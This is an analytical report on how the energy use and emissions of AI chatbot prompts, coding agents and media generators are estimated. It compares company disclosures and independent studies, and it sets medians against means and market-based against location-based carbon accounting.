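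CLEER cannot serve as an independent audit of the companies, because the group behind it calibrates its estimates, for Gemini and other models, against the few figures the companies have disclosed. The group also has a commercial interest. Its founders, Boris Gamazaychikov and Sasha Luccioni, co-created AI Energy Score and now advise companies on measuring AI's footprint, according to Trellis' *Former Salesforce sustainability exec starts AI consulting practice*. They present CLEER as a stopgap, and Gamazaychikov told Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that providers who think the numbers are wrong should "prove it with some actual data". According to Heatmap, no AI company has published a comparison of its models' energy use.

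### Microsoft's simulation of a busy server

Oviedo and colleagues avoid having to guess the batch size by starting from the output of a whole server. Their formula, in its basic form, is:

- energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)

The tokens per second are the server's total across all the requests it is handling, not the speed one user sees. The 3.6 converts kilowatt-seconds to watt-hours.

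Take some illustrative numbers: a server that draws 7 kilowatts and generates 2,000 tokens per second, an answer of 300 tokens and a PUE of 1.2. The result is 1.2 × 7 × 300 ÷ (3.6 × 2,000), or 0.35 Wh. If the same server had so few requests that it generated only 100 tokens per second at the same power, the answer would take 7 Wh. (A half-empty server would in fact draw somewhat less power, so this exaggerates the increase a little.)

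The study ran the calculation 10,000 times per model, varying the inputs. Answers had a median length of 300 tokens, server power centred on 70% of the maximum, and PUE mostly lay between 1.05 and 1.40. Throughput came from published benchmarks of fully loaded H100 servers. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. The mean was higher than the median. With the long answers of reasoning models, the median rose to 3.91 Wh.

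The estimates are sensitive to the throughput assumed. For 500 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, the benchmarks list 1,300 tokens per second for DeepSeek-R1 and 5,200 for Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra. Even for a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, one source lists 2,050 and another 3,662, a difference that would change the model's estimate by a factor of 1.8.

The simulation also assumes that servers are always busy. Oviedo and colleagues add the 1.31 multiplier for spare capacity and networking only when they calculate totals for a large service. Applying it to a single query would raise the median to 0.41 Wh.

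From these results they conclude that tests outside production conditions overstate energy per query by 4 to 20 times. The range comes from a few comparisons with their own simulation. The International Energy Agency's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is 3.6 times theirs, AI Energy Score's adjusted result for Llama 3.1 70B is 11 times theirs, and the agency's estimate for another open model, Mixtral 8x22B, is 21 times theirs. Caravaca and colleagues found an even larger effect by direct measurement, so only the exact multiples depend on the simulation being right.

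Everyone who wrote the study works for Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and benefits if the public believes that AI uses little energy. The researchers declare this, and they used open models and public benchmarks, so a sceptic can rerun the calculation with less favourable inputs. The most favourable input is the assumption that servers are full, and only a provider's own records could show how often that is true.

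### The agreement near 0.3 watt-hours

Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, the simulation's 0.31 and the 0.42 of Jegham and colleagues are all close to Altman's 0.34 and Google's 0.24. Oviedo and colleagues count both company figures as consistent with theirs because they fall within the interquartile range. That test is easy to pass because the range mainly describes how much queries differ, above all in length, and is not a margin of error around a typical query. A company could misstate its median by a factor of nearly two in either direction and still fall within the range.

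The outside estimates also agree less than they seem to. Epoch AI assumed an answer of 500 tokens, while Jegham and colleagues assumed 300 and the simulation used a median of 300. At 300 tokens, Epoch AI's figure would be about 0.18 Wh, less than half of Jegham and colleagues' 0.42 Wh. Unlike Google, none of the three includes the energy used by idle machines in its per-query figure.

The three estimates are also not fully independent. All of them rely on the same Nvidia server specification, which gives a maximum power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100s. Oviedo and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis to support treating models above 200 billion parameters as a fair stand-in for GPT-4o. If that guess about GPT-4o's size is badly wrong, both their estimate and Epoch AI's are wrong.

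Estimates for an open model, whose size is public, ought to agree better than estimates for a secret one. For Llama 3.1 70B they do not:

| Source | Wh per query | Method | Equipment counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (AI Energy Score) | 1.72 | Measured, one request at a time | GPUs |
| Jegham and colleagues | 1.10 | Inferred from API speed, eight requests assumed | Server and building overhead |
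| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 | Simulated, full server | Server and building overhead |
| Caravaca and colleagues | 0.08 | Measured, batched | GPUs |
| ML.ENERGY | 0.04 | Measured, batched | GPUs |

The three lowest figures are reasonably close, allowing for the narrower boundary of the two measurements. The API method's estimate for GPT-4o was within about a third of the simulation's, but here it is twelve times higher, so the agreement for GPT-4o may be partly luck.

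The estimates do make the disclosures plausible for short text answers from 2025 models. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is 0.6 Wh. For GPT-4o to have averaged 3 Wh per prompt, its answers would have to be much longer than most chatbot replies, or OpenAI would have to run its expensive servers far below capacity, which seems unlikely. Outside estimates can therefore cast doubt on a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

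The outside estimates are too imprecise to settle a dispute over a factor of two, so they can't be used to determine which equipment Altman counted, a choice that changes the figure by about that much. His 0.34 Wh lies inside the simulation's interquartile range. If it covered only accelerators, the full figure would be 0.58 to 0.7 Wh, which is close to the upper end of that range.

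## Medians, averages and fixed examples

Even if Google, OpenAI and Mistral had counted the same equipment, their figures would describe different things. Google published a median, Altman gave an "average" without defining it, and Mistral chose a 400-token answer and reported its impacts.

The choice matters because a small number of very demanding prompts can raise the mean, which is the total energy divided by the number of prompts, well above the median. In Garland and Heneghan's model of university AI use, the median request takes 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh, or 2.7 times as much. One request in a hundred takes more than 8.6 Wh, and the most demanding tenth of requests use about 58% of the energy. The model's mix of requests is illustrative, so the ratio of 2.7 is not a measurement of any real service.

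### How Google calculates its median

Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, described Google's median prompt as one that falls in the middle of the range of energy demand. That is how most readers would understand the word, but Google cannot meter individual prompts and so does not rank them. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models instead:

1. They calculate the average energy per prompt for each model.
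2. They sort the models from the lowest average to the highest.
3. They go up the list, adding each model's share of text prompts, until the running total reaches 50%.
4. They report the average for the model at which this happens.

Google can calculate its figure for a single day or a whole month, and the published 0.24 Wh is for May 2025. That figure is the mean energy per prompt of one model. The method ignores variation within a model, so a one-line reply and a long essay count the same if the same model produced both.

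A true median hardly changes when a few prompts become extremely demanding. Google's figure is this stable only if those prompts go to a model other than the middle one in its ranking. If some users send very long documents to the middle model, its average rises, and so does the published figure. If a service ran everything on one model, a "median" calculated this way would equal its mean. Google does not say how many models it ranked.

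The averaging could make Google's figure higher than a true median. In Garland and Heneghan's model, ordinary chat requests use a mean of 0.261 Wh and a median of 0.140 Wh. If prompts to Google's middle model varied as much, half of them would use less than about 0.13 Wh.

Google calculated its carbon and water figures from the median energy figure, so 0.26 mL of water is not the median water use per prompt.

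### An invented example

Suppose a service runs a small model that uses 0.10 Wh per prompt, a middle one that uses 0.24 Wh and a large one that uses 2.0 Wh. The table applies Google's procedure to three ways of dividing traffic among them. The numbers are invented, although 0.24 Wh matches Google's published figure.

| Share of prompts (small / middle / large) | Median by Google's procedure | Mean |
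|---|---|---|
| 45% / 35% / 20% | 0.24 Wh | 0.53 Wh |
| 51% / 29% / 20% | 0.10 Wh | 0.52 Wh |
| 45% / 6% / 49% | 0.24 Wh | 1.04 Wh |

In the first row, the small model handles 45% of prompts and the small and middle models together handle 80%, so the median prompt goes to the middle model and uses 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.24 + 0.20 × 2.0, or 0.53 Wh.

In the second row, the service moves six percentage points of traffic from the middle model to the small one. The small model now serves just over half the prompts, so the median drops from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh. The mean and the electricity bill both fall by less than 2%.

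The third row is the same as the first, except that 29 percentage points of traffic have moved from the middle model to the large one. The service uses almost twice as much electricity as in the first row for the same number of prompts, but the median is unchanged.

These jumps occur because the procedure can only return the average of one of the models, never a value in between. They would be smaller for a service with many models of similar efficiency. Still, a change in Google's median, such as the 33-fold reduction it reported for the year to May 2025, may not match the change in its mean. Google has not published the mean for either the start or the end of that year.

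### Why a median does not give a total

Multiplying the mean energy per prompt by the number of prompts gives the total energy, but multiplying the median generally does not. For the traffic in the table's first row, 100 prompts use about 53 Wh, while 100 times the median is 24 Wh.

Garland and Heneghan found this mistake in a *Washington Post* article by Dunn and Zhao about students' use of chatbots. The article equated a median query with one second of microwave use and compared 100 queries to heating a burrito. In Garland and Heneghan's model, 100 times the median is 29.7 Wh, but 100 queries use 79.7 Wh on average.

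The Microsoft simulation in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* suggests how much the median and average can differ for a large service. Its median is 0.31 Wh per query, which multiplied by a billion queries would give 0.31 billion watt-hours, or 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh). But when Oviedo and colleagues added up the energy of the simulated queries, they got 0.73 GWh per billion, an average of 0.73 Wh each.

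Part of this gap comes from the 1.31 multiplier for redundancy, networking and uneven demand. Uneven demand adds energy because a partly idle server still draws a good deal of power. The study assumes that load averages 75% of its daily peak. At that level, a server uses 81% as much energy as at full load, which works out to 8% more per query.

Without the multiplier, the mean is about 0.56 Wh (0.73 ÷ 1.31), which is 1.8 times the median. Much of the remaining difference comes from answer length. Oviedo and colleagues drew the lengths from an exponential distribution, in which longer answers are steadily rarer. Its mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median answer of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430. The simulation also pools three models that differ in efficiency, which spreads the results further.

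Even a mean gives the right total only for the mix of requests it was calculated from. Garland and Heneghan estimate that a university with 20,000 students currently generates 19.4 million model calls a year, which use 17.3 megawatt-hours (MWh). Multiplying those calls by the median of 0.297 Wh gives 5.8 MWh, a third of the modelled total. Using the mean of 0.797 Wh gives 15.4 MWh, which is still 11% too low because the university's requests, some of which come from automated tools, are more demanding on average than those used to calculate the mean.

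### Google's defence and its critics

Elsworth and colleagues wanted a figure that represents a typical user's behaviour and remains comparable over time. They object to the mean because small groups of prompts, those with many tokens or those sent to models with few users, use a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers also vary considerably in size over time. If Google launched a model that few people used at first, for instance, its half-idle machines would raise the mean even if energy per prompt stayed the same for everyone else.

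Mytton considers the median justified. He points out that the number of tokens grows as a conversation continues, so long sessions could skew the results, especially a mean.

This defence is convincing for someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary question uses, but it is a weaker reason to publish only the median. Analysts often set outliers aside because they suspect errors in the data, but Google's energy-intensive prompts use real electricity. In the first row of the table, the large model answers a fifth of the prompts and uses about three-quarters of the energy.

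The median prompt can also understate a typical user's energy use. A person who sent 20 prompts in the proportions of that first row would use 10.6 Wh on average, not the 4.8 Wh found by multiplying the median by 20. If most people rarely send demanding prompts, the median describes their use well. Google has the records to check this but has not published energy use per user.

The best-known objections came from Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who studies AI's water use, and Alex de Vries-Gao, who published the 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT in 2023 as Alex de Vries. Google had cited earlier estimates by both researchers. Calma reports in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, an article for The Verge, that both called Google's comparison with their work "apples-to-oranges" because they had estimated averages and Google had reported a median.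 Ren also faulted Google for not giving the number of words or tokens behind the median.

The statistics do differ, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If Gemini's mean were 1.8 to 2.7 times its median, as in the two models above, a prompt would use 0.43 to 0.65 Wh on average. De Vries-Gao's 3 Wh would be 5 to 7 times that average, compared with 12.5 times Google's median. Neither ratio comes from Gemini's own traffic, so this is only a rough correction.

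The same correction would raise Google's water figure from 0.26 mL to between 0.47 and 0.70 mL. Google had compared its median with an estimate of 50 mL from a paper Ren co-wrote. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, defended Google on most points but noted that 50 mL was the top of that paper's range and that the paper's average for the United States was 16.9 mL. The corrected Gemini figure is still 24 to 36 times lower than that average. Part of the remaining gap comes from the water used by power plants, which Ren counted and Google did not.

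Ren's complaint about token counts is harder to answer. PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'* reported more broadly that Google had not shared figures for how it arrived at the median. Google published the procedure but not the inputs, which include each model's average energy, its share of prompts and the length of its answers.

Under Google's procedure, knowing the average length of the middle model's answers would make it much easier to compare Gemini with other models. If energy rises in proportion to answer length, an average of about 260 tokens, as in the chatbot dataset that Epoch AI consulted, would mean that a 400-token answer like Mistral's uses 0.37 Wh. An average of 500 tokens would mean that the same answer uses only 0.19 Wh. Without the actual average, outsiders can compare Gemini with another model on equal work only to within about a factor of two.

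Mytton would have liked Google to publish energy per token and the 90th and 99th percentiles, because leaving out the percentiles could hide the worst-case load. If Google calculated these percentiles the way it calculated the median, they would show less than he hopes, because each would also be an average for a whole model. In the first row of the table, both would be 2.0 Wh, no matter how much energy the large model's longest answers used.

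### OpenAI's "average" query

Altman's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced in full, is a two-sentence aside in parentheses. Its phrase "the average query" could mean total energy divided by the number of queries. It could also mean a typical query, in which case the figure might be a median or an engineer's estimate for a query of average length.

Even if OpenAI and Google counted the same equipment, which company uses less energy for a typical prompt would depend on whether Altman meant 0.34 Wh as a median or a mean. If it is a median, it is higher than Gemini's 0.24 Wh. If it is a mean, the ratios from the two models imply a ChatGPT median of about 0.13 to 0.19 Wh, which is lower than Gemini's.

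Researchers often overlook the distinction between means and medians when they compare estimates. Oviedo and colleagues test both company figures against the distribution around their median of 0.31 Wh. If Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh is a mean, it should be compared with their mean of about 0.56 Wh, and it is about 40% lower. Bahi adjusts the estimates in his TokWatt database for differences in the equipment counted, but not for the statistic reported. He finds that five estimates for ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar service agree within a factor of 1.8. Comparing a mean with a median could by itself produce a difference of that size.

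The ambiguity has a larger effect on totals. Oviedo and colleagues cite a figure of about 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. Those queries used 0.85 GWh a day if 0.34 Wh is the mean, or between 1.5 and 2.3 GWh if it is the median and the same two ratios apply.

### Mistral's 400-token answer

Mistral avoids choosing between a mean and a median by fixing the answer's length in advance at 400 tokens. Elsworth and colleagues call 400 tokens a typical response, but Mistral has not published how long Le Chat's answers usually are. In the Microsoft simulation, 400 tokens would fall between the median of 300 and the mean of about 430.

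A fixed length makes it easier to compare models. If two companies both reported on 400-token answers, a difference between their figures could not be due to one company's users asking for longer texts. The figure can also be scaled to other lengths. Oviedo and colleagues found that energy rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens generated, so an 800-token answer from Mistral's model would cause about 2.3 gCO₂e instead of 1.14. Similarly, a person who knew how many tokens Le Chat generated in a year could estimate its total emissions, but knowing only the number of answers would not be enough.

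The drawback is that the figure does not reflect changes in the length of a model's answers. If a new model wrote answers twice as long, its emissions per answer would roughly double, but its emissions per 400 tokens could stay the same. The length of the prompt can also still vary, and a 400-token summary of a long report takes more energy than a 400-token reply to a one-line question.

The most useful statistic depends on the question. A median suits someone asking how much electricity an ordinary prompt uses, and a fixed example suits someone choosing between two models for the same task. Anyone estimating the electricity use of a whole service, or of an organisation that buys it, needs a mean. Of the three companies' figures, only Altman's might be a mean.

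## Long answers, agents, images and video

Google's 0.24 Wh figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini Apps. It excludes image and video generation and the AI answers in Google Search. *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Google's Partha Ranganathan told reporters that adding other products could make the calculation "apples and oranges", because people use the app and Search very differently. That is a good reason not to average the two, but Google could still publish a separate figure for Search. Savannah Goodman, who heads Google's Advanced Energy Labs, said at the same briefing that the company was still working on images, video and deep research, a mode in which the model searches the web and writes a long report.

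Altman did not say what his 0.34 Wh covers. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, listed some of the missing details, including which model answered, whether the figure includes web search and deep research, and whether it counts the hidden instructions that a company adds to each prompt. Mistral's figures cover only a 400-token text answer from Le Chat.

### Why longer answers use more energy

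Energy use rises roughly with the number of tokens a model writes, because each new token takes another pass through the model. The count includes the tokens a reasoning model writes while working out its answer, even if the user never reads them.

Energy use can also rise faster than answer length. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ML.ENERGY team, compared ordinary conversation with problem-solving by reasoning models on Nvidia B200 GPUs. The reasoning answers were about ten times as long (6,988 tokens against 717) but used 25 times the GPU energy (1.28 Wh against 0.05 Wh). Long answers take up more of the chip's memory, so it can process fewer of them at once. For the model Qwen 3 32B, the largest possible batch fell from 512 requests to 128, and energy per token doubled.

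Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found that turning on a model's thinking mode increased the number of tokens per mathematics problem by 21% to 75% but changed energy per token by less than 1%. This is compatible with the earlier result, because they ran one problem at a time and had no batch to shrink.

In the Microsoft simulation of a whole service, Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer from 300 tokens to 5,000, and the median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh per query. That is 13 times the energy for about 17 times the tokens, a smaller increase than expected from the ML.ENERGY measurements. The researchers assumed that a server's speed stops changing beyond 4,000 tokens, and they acknowledge that this probably underestimates the energy of very long answers.

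In the simulation, a billion ordinary queries use 0.7 GWh, but the total rises to 1.7 GWh if one in ten is long. The long queries then use about 60% of the electricity. Oviedo and colleagues chose one in ten so that long queries would account for roughly half of all tokens, as they do in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. With the simulation's own answer lengths, however, a tenth of queries would account for about 65% of the tokens. To account for half, only about 6% of queries would need to be long, and the total would be about 1.3 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues also expect efficiency improvements to offset much of the growth, reducing the 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh.

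### Coding agents

An agent is a program that lets a model work in steps. At each step, the model specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries it out and sends the result back to the model in a new request, along with the whole conversation so far. Couch found that one short prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led to five or ten requests, and that instructions and tool descriptions took up almost 20,000 tokens before the user typed anything.

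Most of the tokens an agent processes are therefore repeated from earlier requests. Providers cache the intermediate results for these tokens between requests, but the model still has to read the cached results each time it generates a new token. Estimates of agents' energy use differ mainly in how much energy they assign to that reading.

Couch took token counts from Claude Code's logs and converted them to energy using Epoch AI's estimate for very long queries. Anthropic charges a tenth as much for cached input as for new input, so Couch assumed that cached input also takes a tenth of the energy, but acknowledged that prices also reflect business strategy. Couch estimated that the median session, with 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, used 41 Wh and that a median working day used 1,300 Wh.

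The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar calculation in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion processed tokens. He estimated that this used 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh in total across three published methods.

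That range is probably too narrow. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks, covering nearly a billion tokens, and estimated that it used either 10 or 248 kWh, depending on the method. The lower figure comes from EcoLogits, an open-source estimator that calculates the chips' energy from output tokens alone. The higher figure comes from the team's own model, which also counts the energy used to read cached text, about 90% of the computing energy in that estimate.

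Both logs had almost the same mix of tokens, with about 95% cached and 0.4% output, so the results can be compared per million tokens. Hausfather's central estimate works out to 53 Wh per million, compared with 10 Wh for EcoLogits and 250 Wh for the model that counts cached reading. His eight weeks would have taken 32 kWh at the EcoLogits rate and 800 kWh at the higher rate.

Neither extreme is well supported. Vartziotis and colleagues tested their model against requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, but a typical request in their log had more than 150,000 tokens. They place their own figures at or near the high end of the plausible range. EcoLogits estimates the same chip energy whether the input is one line or an entire code library.

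A rough check against company-wide power use suggests that the lowest rate, from EcoLogits, is too low. Couch's estimate comes to about 75 Wh per dollar spent on tokens. At Anthropic's annual revenue, then about $10 billion, that rate implies 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company used more than 80 megawatts for inference. The EcoLogits rate would imply about 12 megawatts, if Couch's mix of tokens and spending is typical of Anthropic's customers. The check cannot rule out the highest rate, because 80 megawatts is a minimum.

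Researchers have measured the energy use of agents only with open models on their own machines. Luo and colleagues had a model with 27 billion parameters attempt 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems. One task took 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh, for the whole server, including the time the GPUs spent waiting for a test to finish but excluding the building's cooling. The server handled only one agent at a time and used 63 times as much energy per token written as it did when busy with chat requests. At the chat rate, the same task would have taken about 13 Wh, although the long context would prevent a commercial service from batching agents as tightly as short chats.

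Another agent, tested in *AgentStop* (2026), used far less energy on the same benchmark. It ran on a consumer device, using a model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. A task could take as many as 50 to 60 model calls, and a failed run used about 3 Wh. The agent solved 18.8% of the tasks. If successful runs used as much energy as failed ones, the agent used about 16 Wh per solved task, counting the failed runs.

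### Images and video

Image and video generators usually work by diffusion. They start from random noise and refine the whole image or clip over a fixed number of steps. The energy they use depends on the number of steps, the resolution and, for video, the number of frames, so it can't be estimated from token counts as it is for text.

Chung and colleagues measured open image and video generators on B200 GPUs at their most efficient settings. A single video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules, or about 7 to 322 Wh. The highest figure was for a 129-frame video from HunyuanVideo, which lasts roughly five seconds at 24 frames a second. Images took roughly 10 to 100 times less energy than video, with a 20-fold spread between models. Larger models did not always use more energy. One image model with 1.5 billion parameters used more than another with 8.1 billion, largely because it ran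 50 steps instead of 28.

These figures count only GPUs, so the fairest comparison is with the 0.14 Wh that Google's accelerators use for a median text prompt. One video takes roughly 50 to 2,300 times as much. Commercial generators could be more or less efficient. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) also found that energy use differs by orders of magnitude between open video models, and it notes that its tests of public code miss optimisations a company might use. It did not measure the energy of generating sound, which commercial systems such as Google's Veo often add.

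Asking a chatbot about a picture also uses extra energy, even though the answer is text. In the ML.ENERGY tests, adding an image to the prompt multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding a video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15.

### Prompt, token, task or session

For a chatbot, the message a person types and the request a model receives are nearly the same thing. With an agent they come apart. The Climate Brink's log has about 12 model calls for each typed prompt, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives a range of 5 to more than 50 calls per request. The available figures also use different units:

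| Source | Unit | Energy (Wh) | Basis | Equipment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Measured | Machines, idle capacity, building |
| Couch | Median Claude Code session | 41 | Token logs and estimated rates | Chips, servers, building |
| The Climate Brink | Typed Claude Code prompt (mean) | 150 | Token logs and estimated rates | Data centre; varies by method |
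| The Climate Brink | Median Claude Code session | 600 | Token logs and estimated rates | Data centre; varies by method |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Claude Code model call (mean) | 2.6 or 65 | Token logs and two estimators | Chips, servers, building |
| Luo and colleagues | Benchmark coding task | 830 | Measured, one agent at a time | Whole server |
| *AgentStop* | Failed benchmark coding task | 3 | Measured on a local device | Local device |
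| Chung and colleagues | One generated video | 7–322 | Measured | GPUs |

Google's method could in principle account for agents, since dividing electricity use by the number of user prompts would include the energy of every intermediate step. A median would still not reflect the energy agents use if they received fewer than half the prompts.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes emissions per million tokens as the standard unit, reported alongside electricity, because companies already track tokens for billing. This unit accounts for both long answers and repeated calls, but for an agent, the figure depends heavily on which tokens are counted. The typical request examined by Vartziotis and colleagues had 804 new input tokens, 153,355 cached ones and 389 output tokens, and they modelled its energy use at 11.5 Wh. That is 30 Wh per thousand output tokens, or 0.07 Wh per thousand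 tokens of all kinds. A per-token figure therefore needs separate rates for new input, cached input and output, and even those rates rise with the length of the conversation.

Energy per token can also make a wordy model look efficient, since a long answer can use little energy for each token. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing all the energy used, including that of failed attempts, by the number of goals achieved. In one of their tests, an agent failed twice at a logic problem and solved it on the third attempt, using 487 joules over 21 model calls. That is 23 joules per call, and the final attempt alone used 159 joules, about a third of the total. When they ranked models by energy per successful goal instead of energy per attempted goal, the top model changed in 6 of 14 rankings.

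A per-task unit is the closest to what a user wants to know, but it is hard to apply outside a benchmark because somebody has to decide what counts as success. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* rejects it for now because nobody has an auditable measure of output quality. Results can also vary widely between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study by Bai and colleagues in which the number of tokens varied up to 30-fold between runs of the same coding task.

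Sessions are easy to count but have no standard length. Couch's median session used about 600,000 tokens and Hausfather's about ten million, which accounts for most of the gap between their energy figures of 41 and 600 Wh. In the log studied by Vartziotis and colleagues, the cached text read at each step grew fivefold over a session, so the same instruction would usually take more energy late in a session than at the start. They estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut energy use by up to 61%. Sustainable AI Group addresses the lack of a standard length by defining fixed light, typical and heavy sessions for its dashboard, with separate versions for chat and agents.

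### How much use is still short text

Most people who use AI do not run coding agents. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that more than 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, which devote little computing power to reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to such a chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. An average American household would have to send more than 400 such messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. For these users, the companies' figures remain a reasonable guide to their footprint.

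But a small share of users can account for most of the energy. Suppose one person in a hundred used Claude Code as heavily as Hausfather, at about 3 kWh a day, while the other 99 each sent ten chatbot messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message. The heavy user would consume about five times as much electricity as the other 99 combined.

Data on the mix of requests is patchy and comes mostly from services for software developers. OpenRouter's data suggests that long queries already produce about half the tokens there. The Climate Brink cites Anthropic's finding that 97% of its API usage follows patterns dominated by automation. Neither figure covers people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat in a browser, and none of the three companies discloses how its electricity use divides between chat, agents, images and video.

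## Carbon per prompt: electricity contracts or the local grid

Google calculated its figure of 0.03 grams of emissions per prompt using a 2024 carbon factor of 94 grams per kWh, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. Without that credit, the factor is 345 grams per kWh.

### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Both ways of counting come from the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, a set of accounting rules that thousands of companies use to report emissions. The protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Hourly matching of scope 2 emissions can further incentivise decarbonisation* defines these broadly as on-site processes, purchased energy and everything else in the value chain. For a company like Google, Scope 1 includes fuel for backup generators and refrigerant leaks. Scope 2 is mostly emissions from the power stations that generate its electricity. Scope 3 includes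 the manufacture of its servers.

The same emissions can belong to different scopes in different companies' accounts. Emissions from the electricity used for a Gemini prompt are Scope 2 for Google but Scope 3 for a business that pays to use Gemini. Google's figure for the median prompt consists of 0.023 grams of Scope 2 emissions and 0.010 grams of Scope 1 and 3 emissions combined.

### How a contract lowers one figure and not the other

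The GHG Protocol's current rules for bought electricity date from 2015. They require companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions by a location-based method, and also by a market-based method if they have the contractual information, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average generation mix of the grids where a company operates, while the market-based method is based on the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

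A company can contract for clean electricity through a power purchase agreement, a long-term deal to buy the output of a particular plant, often one not yet built. It can also buy certificates, each recording that a clean plant generated a certain amount of electricity, usually one megawatt-hour. Whoever uses the certificate may claim that electricity, even though it went into a shared grid.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh on a grid whose emissions average 400 grams per kWh. Its location-based emissions are 40 tonnes. The owner buys certificates for 75 MWh from a wind farm in the same market. Only the other 25 MWh count towards its market-based emissions, which drop to 10 tonnes, or 100 grams for each kWh used. The location-based total stays at 40 tonnes. For the same electricity use, it falls only if the grid becomes cleaner, which lowers the figure for every customer on it.

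Strictly, the 25 MWh should get the emission factor of the residual mix, which is the electricity left over once all claimed power is removed, because the grid's average factor includes wind power that other buyers have already claimed. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, which covers the 2025 accounts of Google's parent company Alphabet, notes that comprehensive residual factors exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, two companies may count the same clean electricity.

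### Google's figure under both methods

At 345 grams per kWh, the median prompt's 0.24 Wh causes 0.083 grams of emissions instead of 0.023. Adding the same 0.010 grams for Scopes 1 and 3 brings the total to 0.093 grams, nearly three times the published figure.

Google's emission factors for 2024 were the latest available when it published the paper. The company totals that Ernst & Young reviewed allow an estimate for 2025. Alphabet reported Scope 2 emissions of 2.8 million tonnes by the market-based method and 15.1 million by the location-based method. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts electricity use at 43.6 billion kWh. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives about 65 grams per kWh by the market-based method and 347 by the location-based method.

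| Year of the factors | Market-based factor (g/kWh) | Location-based factor (g/kWh) | Market-based total per prompt (g) | Location-based total per prompt (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 135 | 366 | 0.042 | 0.098 |
| 2024 (used by Google) | 94 | 345 | 0.033 | 0.093 |
| 2025 (estimated) | 65 | 347 | 0.026 | 0.093 |

Every row assumes 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.010 grams for Scopes 1 and 3. The estimates for 2025 are rougher than the other factors because they cover offices as well as data centres. Alphabet also counted the cooling and other overhead electricity at some leased data centres under Scope 3. Adding that whole Scope 3 category back would raise the market-based factor to at most 77 grams. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) reports that Scope 2 emissions fell by 3% in 2025, while the data centres' electricity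 use rose by 38%. Working backwards from those changes gives about 92 grams for 2024, close to Google's own 94, so the method seems to work for that year.

The market-based factor halved between 2023 and 2025, while the location-based factor fell by only about 5%. The market-based total for a prompt that used the same amount of electricity throughout would have fallen by more than a third, although the grids had barely changed. The falling market-based factor also contributed to the improvement Google reported for the year to May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that electricity-related emissions per prompt fell 47-fold, combining a 33-fold reduction in energy use with a 1.4-fold reduction in the market-based factor. With location-based factors, the reduction would have been about 35-fold.

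Neither factor covers the Scope 3 emissions from extracting and transporting power station fuel. Alphabet put its emissions from this source and from power line losses at 718,000 tonnes in 2025. Spread over its electricity use, these emissions would add about 0.004 grams to a median prompt. Google's paper does not say whether the 0.010 grams already include any of these emissions.

### One factor for the whole world

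Google applies a single average emissions factor to all its prompts, but its electricity contracts make far more difference in some regions than in others. In North America, they lowered Alphabet's 2025 Scope 2 emissions from 11.7 million tonnes (location-based) to 0.8 million (market-based). In Asia-Pacific, they lowered them only from 2.2 million to 1.9 million, so that region accounts for 15% of the location-based total but two-thirds of the market-based one. By using the average, Google therefore credits a prompt answered in Taiwan with power from American wind and solar farms.

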